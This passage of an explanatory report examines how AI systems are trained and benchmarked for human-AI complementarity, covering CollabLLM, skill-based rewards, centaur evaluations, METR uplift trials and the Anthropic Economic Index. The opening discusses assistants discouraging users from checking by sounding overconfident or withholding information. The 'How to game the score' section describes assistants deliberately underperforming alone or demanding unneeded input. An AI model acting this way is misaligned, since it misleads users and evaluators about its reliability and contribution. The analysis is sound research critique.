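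Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, and checking catches every error but uses 0.1 points' worth of the person's time. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the pair averages 0.90 points with checking and 0.85 without, so training favors replies that encourage people to check. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the average without checking rises to 0.95, and training favors replies that discourage checking, for example by sounding more confident. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an error really does and on whether the person would have agreed to it.

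Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant rewarded for the outcome of joint work might learn to withhold information or to influence people's trust in ways those people never endorsed. They see this as a reason to study the problem, and they also want more research on how people and AI systems work together over long periods. Simulators of the kind used for CollabLLM can't provide evidence about long-term use because each simulated conversation starts afresh, whereas a real user may check the assistant's work less because earlier sessions went well. Records of long-term use exist, but Chen and colleagues note that private companies often hold them and don't give outside researchers access.

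## Assistants rewarded for the person's own improvement

The training targets described so far don't measure whether the person gets better at the work. CollabLLM's reward would be the same whether the user's writing skills improved or declined through the conversation. Other researchers have included the person's performance in the reward. Some measure how much better the person does during the task than they would have otherwise, while others measure how well the person does afterwards without the assistant.

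### Gain over a baseline

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained AI teammates for Honor of Kings by rewarding them for the human player's gains during the game. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They started from Wukong, an AI player whose training rewarded only winning. But in a survey of 30 experienced players, a high personal score got more votes as a goal than victory. The players also wanted to participate more, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

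Gao and colleagues tried the obvious approach of adding the player's points on these goals to the agent's reward, with a second AI model standing in for the human player. The agent learned to follow its partner around for the whole game, and the team won far less often. The reward was flawed because a good player scores points with or without help, so the agent also got credit for points it had not helped to earn.

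Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages:

1. The original agent plays many games alongside the simulated person. From these games, a network learns to predict how well the person will do on their own goals from any point in a game.
2. The agent trains further, and the program subtracts this prediction from the person's result:

gain = person's result with the new agent − predicted result with the original agent

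In half of the second-stage training, the agent played only with other agents, so that it wouldn't forget how to win.

The baseline is a person who already had four AI teammates in the first stage. The method therefore rewards improvement over an older AI rather than uplift over a person playing alone.

The 30 players then each played 20 matches without knowing which agent they were teamed with. Half of the players ranked in the top 1 percent and half in the top 30 percent.

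| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, trained on gain | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, trained on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |

With the new agent, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than the stronger players did with the original one. Players also gave the new agent higher ratings, even though they won less often with it. If they split their matches evenly between the agents, each win rate is based on 150 games, so chance could explain the drops. But a slight drop also appeared in simulations with 10,000 games per agent.

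This doesn't mean that the players improved. In one match, the agent left the player a monster to kill that the original agent would have competed for. The player's resources went up because the agent gave up its own share. An office assistant trained this way might leave the visible successes to its user, who would enjoy the job more without becoming better at it.

Subtracting a fixed baseline also doesn't change which reply is best. Suppose a person would score 60 points alone, and an assistant could give one of two replies that would raise this to 80 or 90. The gains are 20 and 30, so the second reply is better whether or not the developer subtracts the 60. In theory, the same holds for the game, because the prediction depends on the situation and not on what the agent does next. The new agent therefore probably did better than the one that followed its partner around because its training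 was steadier rather than because it had a different goal.

The baseline, the person's unaided score, matters more over months of use because the assistant can change it. If relying on the assistant lowers that score from 60 to 50 while the assisted score stays at 80, the measured gain grows from 20 to 30. Gao and colleagues avoid this by freezing the baseline before the second stage. But a company that kept remeasuring the baseline would count the lost skill as progress.

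### Choosing help for its effect on later tests

An assistant can't profit from this kind of decline if its reward is the person's unaided performance. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simple task. Participants chose the better of two exercise programs for a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. For each question, the system picked one of four kinds of help:

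- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation with an explanation, but only if the participant clicked to see it

The reward combined two results:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

The weight λ determines how much present accuracy the system should give up for later skill. Suppose people are 90 percent accurate now and 60 percent accurate later if they get a recommendation, but 75 percent accurate now and 70 percent accurate later if they get only an explanation. The system should then give the recommendation if λ is below 0.6 and only the explanation if λ is above 0.6. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not their managers, should choose λ.

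To collect training data, the researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and tested them without help before, between and after the assisted questions. The algorithm then used the full record to credit each instance of help with the person's later answer on the same topic, and worked out which kind of help received the most credit in each of 64 situations. These situations differed in the topic, the person's knowledge, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the person's "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Learning from existing records in this way is called offline reinforcement learning, and it means the algorithm doesn't have to learn by trial and error on people.

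The researchers produced one set of rules for accuracy, with λ at 0, and another for learning, with λ at 1. In the first experiment, 316 people used either one of these sets or a standard system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The accuracy rules beat the standard system. With them, people high in need for cognition got 75 percent of the questions right, compared with 59 percent for people alone and 71.4 percent for the AI alone, so these pairs achieved team complementarity.

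However, the system knew when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which a real system would not. In those cases the accuracy rules mostly withheld help, though with only two options, the system could have recommended the other one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, and it probably makes the accuracy gains larger than they would be in practice.

Optimizing for learning mostly failed, even with this advantage. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the later unaided questions after using the learning rules than after using the accuracy rules. People high in need for cognition did about equally well after using either. Neither group learned significantly more than people who used the standard system. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the learning rules had no significant advantage over any alternative, including randomly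 chosen help.

There are several likely reasons for this. The training data contained little information about learning, because each test had one question per topic and a single right or wrong answer determined the credit for four instances of help. The second experiment had more test questions but fewer assisted ones, so people had less opportunity to learn. Finally, the explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

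A later version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, adds that the researchers knew of only one kind of help shown to teach people in such settings, explanations without recommendations, and that the evidence came from a single study. An algorithm that chooses which help to give can't improve learning if none of the available kinds teach well. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

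### A coach rewarded for independence

Motor skills may suit this kind of reward better, because a learner's mistakes show up within seconds. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI coach for people learning to race a simulated drone through a series of gates. An expert AI pilot computes its own commands, and the drone carries out a mixture:

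executed command = w × expert's command + (1 − w) × learner's command

The coach adjusts w continuously between 0, where the learner flies, and 1, where the expert flies, so it can help more at a difficult gate and less on an easy stretch.

Wang and colleagues call the coach's objective the "value of independence". It is how well the learner would do from this moment on if all help stopped. The learner's own objective is to fly well now, with help, so the learner would gladly accept more assistance than the coach should give. The value of independence is expensive to calculate at every moment, so in training the coach earns the change in the learner's skill level instead:

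reward = skill now − skill one step earlier

If more skilled learners do better alone, making improvement more likely at every skill level provably also raises the value of independence.

Nobody can measure a real person's skill level directly, so the coach trained on simulated learners. A simulated novice steers almost at random, and a skilled learner steers much like the expert. Under the simulation's rules for how skill changes, beginners are the most likely to improve after a success, while skilled learners are the most likely to learn from a failure. Wang and colleagues varied these probabilities to cover different kinds of learners, but they did not derive the rules from data on how people learn to fly. As with simulated chat users, the objective therefore includes the developers' assumptions about people. With real learners, the coach estimates skill from how quickly they get through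 each gate.

In the user study, 33 people flew two test laps, trained for about 40 minutes and then flew two more test laps. One group had the new coach. Another had a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and a third had a copilot that corrected the learner only as much as needed to fly safely and finish the course.

| | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Coach rewarded for independence | 27.9% | 3.52 |
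| Help reduced on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Minimal correction | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The group with the new coach clearly improved, but with only 11 people per group, the differences between the coaches could be due to chance (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16). No group practiced without an AI, so the study can't show whether the coach is better than ordinary practice. The final laps also came right after training, so it's unclear how much of the skill lasted.

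### When help now lowers skill later

Experiments with ordinary AI assistants show why a developer can't assume that higher scores during the task lead to more skill afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students GPT-4 in mathematics lessons, as described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One version of the assistant, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other, GPT Tutor, had instructions designed to protect learning.

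*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students using GPT Base did 48 percent better during practice than students without AI, and students using GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI. A reward for gains during practice would therefore have favored GPT Base over no AI.

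According to a summary in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), GPT Tutor produced the larger gain during practice, and its safeguards partly prevented the later harm. So the two objectives don't always conflict, and they conflict most when the assistant does the thinking that the person needs to practice.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in adults solving fraction problems. In their second experiment, which included 585 people in the analysis, half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 11 problems. The researchers then removed it without warning. On three further problems, people who had used the AI got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent in the control group. (The gap in their first experiment was larger, 57 to 74 percent, but its rules for excluding participants probably exaggerated it.)

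The harm was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65 percent right on the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications got 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. The groups had scored about the same on an earlier test. But people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying once the AI was gone.

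Research on programmers learning something new at work bears more directly on the economic question. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several jobs at once. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. The engineers had to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

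The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Those who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

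People used the assistant in very different ways. The four who left all the coding to it were the fastest, but they belonged to a set of heavy users who averaged below 40 percent on the quiz. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, were the second-fastest group overall and belonged to a set that averaged 65 percent or more. This suggests that learning need not take much extra time. But the groups are tiny, and Anthropic cautions that the comparison doesn't show that the way people used the AI caused their scores. The quiz also came minutes after the work, so it doesn't measure who would be the better programmer a year later.

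### What a reward for skill leaves open

Testing skill takes time away from building it. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, 18 of the 33 questions were unaided tests. An employer would have to pay for such tests, and workers would have to take them without a tool they normally use. The assistant's benefit may also take months to appear, and by then many other things will have affected the person's skill.

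Records of ordinary use are much cheaper to collect, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they come mostly from people who are already skilled and don't show whether their skill changes. Controlled studies do measure learning, but mostly among students and novices, and not over long periods of everyday work. Surveys offer only indirect clues. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they program with AI, they less often read documentation, step through code with a debugger or learn new programming languages. They did not report finding and fixing bugs less often. Reading documentation less could mean that developers learn less, or that the AI finds the relevant paragraph faster.

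Whether an assistant appears to harm learning can also depend on the test. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. The agent's users built better games but understood their own code much less well. Yet when both groups had to extend their games without the agent, its users did about as well as the others, because they started from better code. A developer who rewarded only later unaided work would therefore have missed the harm to comprehension.

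Users may not want the assistant that teaches them more. The students who used the agent recognized that they understood less but still preferred it. Even those who had used the chatbot preferred the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One student asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can build it. If a developer also trains on user ratings, those ratings will push the assistant back toward giving answers. Users might be more willing to accept an option to switch between the two, which the chatbot group rated 4.1, slightly higher than the agent. But people with a deadline may rarely choose the slower mode.

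The student's question is also relevant to the gap between skill and labor complementarity. The drone coach needs an expert AI pilot to teach anyone, so it can only teach a skill that a machine already has. Liu and colleagues' assistant likewise had the solution to every fraction problem. These skills may still be worth having, but a reward for learning them is the same whether or not employers will pay for them. A coach that taught them to many people would also make them less scarce.

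Some skills may keep their value because people need them to supervise AI. This is why Shen and Tamkin's quiz emphasized debugging, reading code and understanding concepts more than writing code. But novices need jobs where they can learn these skills. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose a skill from beginners who never acquire it, and reports that companies are already hiring fewer beginners.

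Timing also matters, because AI may take over a task before the person recoups the time spent learning it. Suppose learning from an assistant takes a junior developer 100 extra hours over a year, worth $40 each, and the resulting skill raises the developer's pay by $5 an hour. The developer recoups the $4,000 after 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If AI takes over the task after three months, the developer has lost money, even though the assistant received its full reward for teaching.

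## Benchmarks that score a human and an AI together

Developers can also pursue complementarity by judging finished systems on how well people work with them, without changing how they train a model. *Position* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should use more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Most benchmarks test the AI alone, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, think steers developers toward replacing people. In *AI should not be an imitation game*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page about the project, Haupt says that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." He and Brynjolfsson expect centaur evaluations to redirect research.

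This is plausible but hard to test, because developers also respond to what customers pay for. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) later applied principal–agent theory, the economics of setting incentives for someone else, to how a benchmark should weight its items.

The proposal also has practical advantages. Once models answer nearly every question on an exam-style benchmark correctly, their scores no longer show which model is better. A test without human users also can't show whether they can act on an explanation, catch a mistake or get a useful answer to a follow-up question.

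### What the organizer has to decide

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the organizer of a centaur evaluation has to specify three things:

- **The human:** whether competitors bring their own participants or the organizer recruits them, and how much training they get. Simulated participants are also an option.
- **The interface:** what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how they submit their work.
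- **The scoring:** how to grade the result, and how much human time and computing power the pair may use.

The organizer can then describe the pair as if it were a small firm:

Y = f(K, L)

The pair's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's budget of tokens or computing power and L is minutes of human time. The person's score alone is f(0, L), and the AI's is f(K, 0). The Lab recommends reporting all three, along with how much the score rises for each additional minute or token.

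With a few more measurements, an organizer could check for a form of labor complementarity by testing whether extra human time raises the score more when the AI budget is bigger. Suppose that with a small budget, giving the person 30 minutes instead of 10 raises the score from 50 to 60. If the same extra time raises the score from 70 to 85 with a large budget, AI and human time are complements on this task. If it raises the score only from 70 to 74, they are substitutes, even though the pair scores higher than with the small budget. The Lab's list of quantities to report doesn't include this comparison, and its result would be in score points, not wages.

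The main obstacle is the need for human participants. Working with them takes time and money, their results are harder to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. The Lab suggests using crowdwork platforms, A/B tests in existing products, and competitions between human–AI teams. Organizers could also open existing benchmarks to human–AI pairs, which is easier than designing new tasks but may resemble real work less. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but the Lab notes that researchers don't yet widely trust any simulator. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated participants for quick design changes and reserve real ones for systems close to release.

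Haupt presented the proposal in July 2025. In November 2026, the project's page still described its centaur evaluations as "being prepared". Other researchers have taken up the idea. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on labor-market tasks, cites the proposal in arguing that human feedback should be part of the test's design.

### Tasks selected because the AI fails alone

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a programming benchmark that scores a human and an AI together. They took ordinary programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code so that AI alone would fail. They also added tedious work to slow down people working without AI. They accepted a task template only if a widely used commercial model solved at most one of 20 versions of it and no leading model solved more than one of 10.

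The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates. Each did four tasks, two alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and had up to an hour per task. The main AI model was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading models in mid-2025.

| | Tasks solved | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.7% | 19.2% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing technical failures | 2.9% | 30.1% |
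| Person alone | 18.9% | 33.5% |
| Person with AI | 31.1% | 50.3% |

The pairs achieved team complementarity, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). But Luo and colleagues partly built this result into the benchmark by including only tasks that the AI could hardly ever do alone. This made the person the stronger partner every time, so any improvement over the person working alone counted as team complementarity. The result therefore can't show how common complementarity is in programming.

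The need for collaboration may not last either. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it is "model-relative", since better models may solve some of these tasks alone, and they see the benchmark as a way to track this change. They also released 450 versions of the tasks with software that tests an AI without a person, and they hope their work will help develop "truly autonomous coding agents". A developer could therefore use this centaur benchmark as a list of things that AI can't yet do without people, and train models to do them alone.

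### What developers learn from tests of autonomous work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures autonomous work directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

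This score measures how often a client could give a project to the AI instead of hiring a freelancer, but not how useful the AI is on the other 58.7 percent of projects. Suppose two agents each succeed on 40 percent of projects. When the first fails, it leaves a draft that a freelancer can fix in an hour, but when the second fails, the freelancer has to start again. Both get the same score on the index, even though the first would do better on a test that timed freelancers working with each agent.

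The same goes for tests inside a company. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch can conclude that it still needs its staff, but it can't tell from these results how much more they would get done with each model.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

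To find that out, a researcher has to compare people's work with and without the AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did this in a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed real tasks from these projects, 246 in total, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. The effect is

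S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI banned) − 1

Choosing the tasks before the coin flip makes the measure harder to distort. With AI, programmers may write longer code or split their work into more pieces, so the number of lines or finished pieces could rise even if they get no more done.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so they must have misjudged when it would save time or used it for other reasons, such as to make the work less tiring. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five.

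Such trials are expensive. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. They worked roughly 490 hours, judging from the share of their time that METR's staff reviewed on video, so their pay alone would have come to about $74,000.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. According to METR (2026), the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones needed 4 percent less. The margins of error, at a confidence level of about 95 percent, range from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

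The main difficulty was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

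Withholding tasks that AI would speed up hides its benefits. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference for the rest, so it saves 20 percent overall. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, it will show no saving. The problem was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

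The second trial had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. The quality of the work sometimes differed between the two conditions. Programmers who did something else while an AI agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial showed, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. A centaur evaluation that needs a human-only score will have the same difficulty, because people become less willing to work without AI as it gets more useful.

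One way around this is to estimate the human-only times once and reuse them. The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long each task would have taken a programmer in 2022, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Organizers would then time people doing the same tasks with each new AI. The post estimates that using 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in valuable fields. But the measured gain would depend on the original estimates, and METR's trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves.

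Another option is to compare a new AI with an older one, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

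A speed-up on one fixed task may not carry over to ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and programmers who had been using it mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8. The rate at which projects accepted their work barely changed. Opus 4.8 may have been good enough for most of that work, or something else, such as review by colleagues, may have limited how much projects accepted.

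People also choose different tasks when they have AI. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and finds that the three can differ substantially. Suppose a programmer uses AI to spend one hour building a dashboard that would otherwise have taken 20. That is a 20-fold speed-up, but without AI the programmer would have spent that hour on something else, which might have been almost as useful.

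### How to game the score

A developer can get a good score on a centaur benchmark without making the AI a better partner. In this invented example, each score is the percentage of cases that the person, the AI or the pair gets right.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Together minus AI | Together minus person | Together minus the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
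| Stronger AI, person does nothing | 60 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Original assistant, made worse when alone | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Original assistant, weaker participants | 30 | 70 | 74 | 4 | 44 | 4 |

If the benchmark ranks assistants by the joint score, the stronger AI ranks first with 95, even though the person contributes nothing. Such a ranking would reward the kind of progress that Haupt and Brynjolfsson want to discourage.

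Subtracting the AI's solo score reduces the stronger AI's result to zero. But a developer can then raise the score by making the assistant perform worse alone, for example by having it stop whenever nobody replies. If the assistant's solo score falls from 70 to 40 percent while the pair still gets 80 percent right, the measured human contribution rises from 10 points to 40. An evaluator would struggle to prove bad intent, because a developer might also make an assistant wait for approval for safety.

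If the benchmark subtracts the person's solo score, the developer can raise the measured uplift from 20 points to 44 with the same assistant by recruiting weaker participants, who have more room to improve. The benchmark can also reward a team in which the person does nothing, since the stronger AI still gets 35.

The team's margin over the better of the person and the AI working alone is harder to manipulate, but lowering the AI's solo score still doubles it from 10 to 20. The margin stops growing there because once the AI scores below the person, it is measured from the person's score.

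### Possible repairs

An evaluator could subtract the solo score of a fixed reference model instead of the assistant's own. If the reference model gets 70 percent right, the four rows score 10, 25, 10 and 4. Making the assistant worse at working alone no longer raises its score, but the stronger AI with the idle person ranks first again, because subtracting the same number from every row doesn't change the ranking. The frozen baseline in the video game had the same limitation.

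Having the evaluator randomly assign people from a single pool to the assistants leads to the same result. It stops developers from picking weak participants, but it also makes the average human-only score about the same for every assistant, so ranking by uplift is the same as ranking by joint score. METR's comparison with an older model has this limitation too. It counts hours of active human work, so if a new model needed only half an hour of instructions to reach the target, the speed-up would be 16-fold. Productivity would rise, but mostly because the person had little left to do.

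The evaluator could instead use the reference model to set a minimum solo score, such as 70 percent, and rank the assistants that qualify by the joint score minus their own solo score. The deliberately weakened assistant would not qualify, and the original would rank above the stronger AI, with a gain of 10 points compared with none. However, a developer whose model could get 95 percent right would then rank higher by entering an assistant like the original, and users would get 20 wrong answers in a hundred instead of five. The evaluator could raise the minimum to 95 percent as models improve, but people could then add at most five points.

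A more direct test of the human contribution is to replace the person with a script that approves whatever the AI proposes. With the stronger AI, the script gets 95 percent right, the same as the pair, so the person contributes nothing. If the weakened assistant was only waiting for approval, the script gets 70 percent right, and the measured contribution falls from 40 points back to 10. But a developer could defeat this test by making the assistant ask for information it already has and refuse to continue without an answer. The script would then fail, and the person would get credit for answering unnecessary questions.

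Rewarding an assistant for the value of each additional minute of human time creates a similar incentive. Suppose one assistant helps a person score 80 percent in ten minutes, and 20 more minutes add nothing. Another helps the person score 60 percent in ten minutes and 80 percent in 30. Over those last 20 minutes, the slower assistant earns one point per minute and the faster one earns none.

Luo and colleagues selected tasks that AI can't do alone, which stops a person who contributes nothing from scoring well. This works only until a model learns to do those tasks. The evaluator would then have to keep finding new ones, and the benchmark would cover only the work that still needed people, which might be very little.

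Evaluators could also publish all three scores separately. Readers could then see when the person adds nothing and check whether the participants were unusually weak. But employers could also use the AI's solo score to decide which workers they no longer need.

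## Usage metrics that separate automation from augmentation

A developer can study how customers already use a product instead of recruiting people for a test. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, classifies conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as automation or augmentation. Anthropic (2026) says it wants to understand AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. But a company could also adopt the share of conversations classified as augmentation as a product target, since it is easy to compute and seems to measure what advocates of complementary AI want.

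### How Claude sorts conversations

Anthropic distinguishes five patterns of use:

| Pattern | Counts as | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task | Formatting a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports results back until the task is done | Fixing one error message after another |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Drafting and revising a marketing plan |
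| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation | How neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check finished work | Reviewing a database query |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) explains that Claude itself sorts the conversations. Anthropic's researchers told it to answer "none of the above" liberally. They also match conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, so they can estimate how people use AI for accountants' or nurses' tasks.

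Automation and augmentation can look alike. In the original definitions, a user who likes a draft marketing plan but asks for concrete metrics is doing task iteration, which counts as augmentation. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. Both users read a draft and request a change. Claude judges which category such conversations belong to, so a new version of the classifier could shift the shares even if people's behavior stayed the same.

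The patterns also cover only how a conversation went, not whether the user did better than they would have alone or whether the conversation was related to a job. In February 2026, 42 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, were personal.

### The shares since 2025

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, or API. Anthropic reports this use separately.

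| Data | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| First report, February 2025 | 57% augmentation, 43% automation | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 47% augmentation, about 50% automation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% augmentation | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation down sharply |

The 57 and 43 percent figures come from a research database, which lists them under a later report, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), *Anthropic Economic Index Report*. Kulveit and colleagues cite the 47 percent figure, and Anthropic published the automation figures for August 2025. The last two chat figures come from the trade publication PPC Land.

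The first two shares add up to 100 percent, so they apparently exclude conversations that fit neither group. The August shares add up to a few percent less than 100. If 4 percent of the conversations in the first report fit neither group, augmentation made up about 55 percent of the total, and part of the later drop comes from calculating the shares differently.

The share of chat conversations classed as augmentation can also rise while people collaborate less overall. Anthropic reports that coding is moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API. Suppose 50 of 100 chat conversations are augmentation. Then 20 coding conversations, eight of them augmentation, move to the API, where all 20 become automation. Augmentation is now 42 of the 80 remaining chat conversations, or 52.5 percent, but its share across both channels has fallen from 50 to 42 percent.

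The API figures are even harder to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. In February 2026, automation fell sharply in the API data while augmentation rose only slightly, so the share of usage that fits neither category must have grown. PPC Land attributes the decline in automation to a change in how workflows are classified.

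By June 2026, so many people were giving Claude long tasks to do by itself that Anthropic changed its methods. It now samples conversations continuously instead of one week at a time, and it combines data from chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The main text of the June report gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, but it compares products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code even when the same model did the work, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate.

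The shares can also mislead when some tasks are long, because they count conversations rather than work. Suppose people ask 90 questions that each save them five minutes, and delegate ten projects that would each have taken eight hours. Augmentation makes up 90 percent of the conversations but only 7.5 of the 87.5 hours saved, or about 9 percent.

### Whether the label predicts employment

If augmentation complements workers, employment should hold up better in occupations where people use AI to augment their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined this with records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers firms with data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and measured how employment changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

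Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay changed little.

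The researchers then used the Index to separate kinds of AI use. They estimated how employment varied with an occupation's automation share, augmentation share and total Claude use, all in one regression. The table shows the difference in employment growth associated with a share that is one standard deviation higher, using the Index data from March 2025:

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
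|---|---|---|
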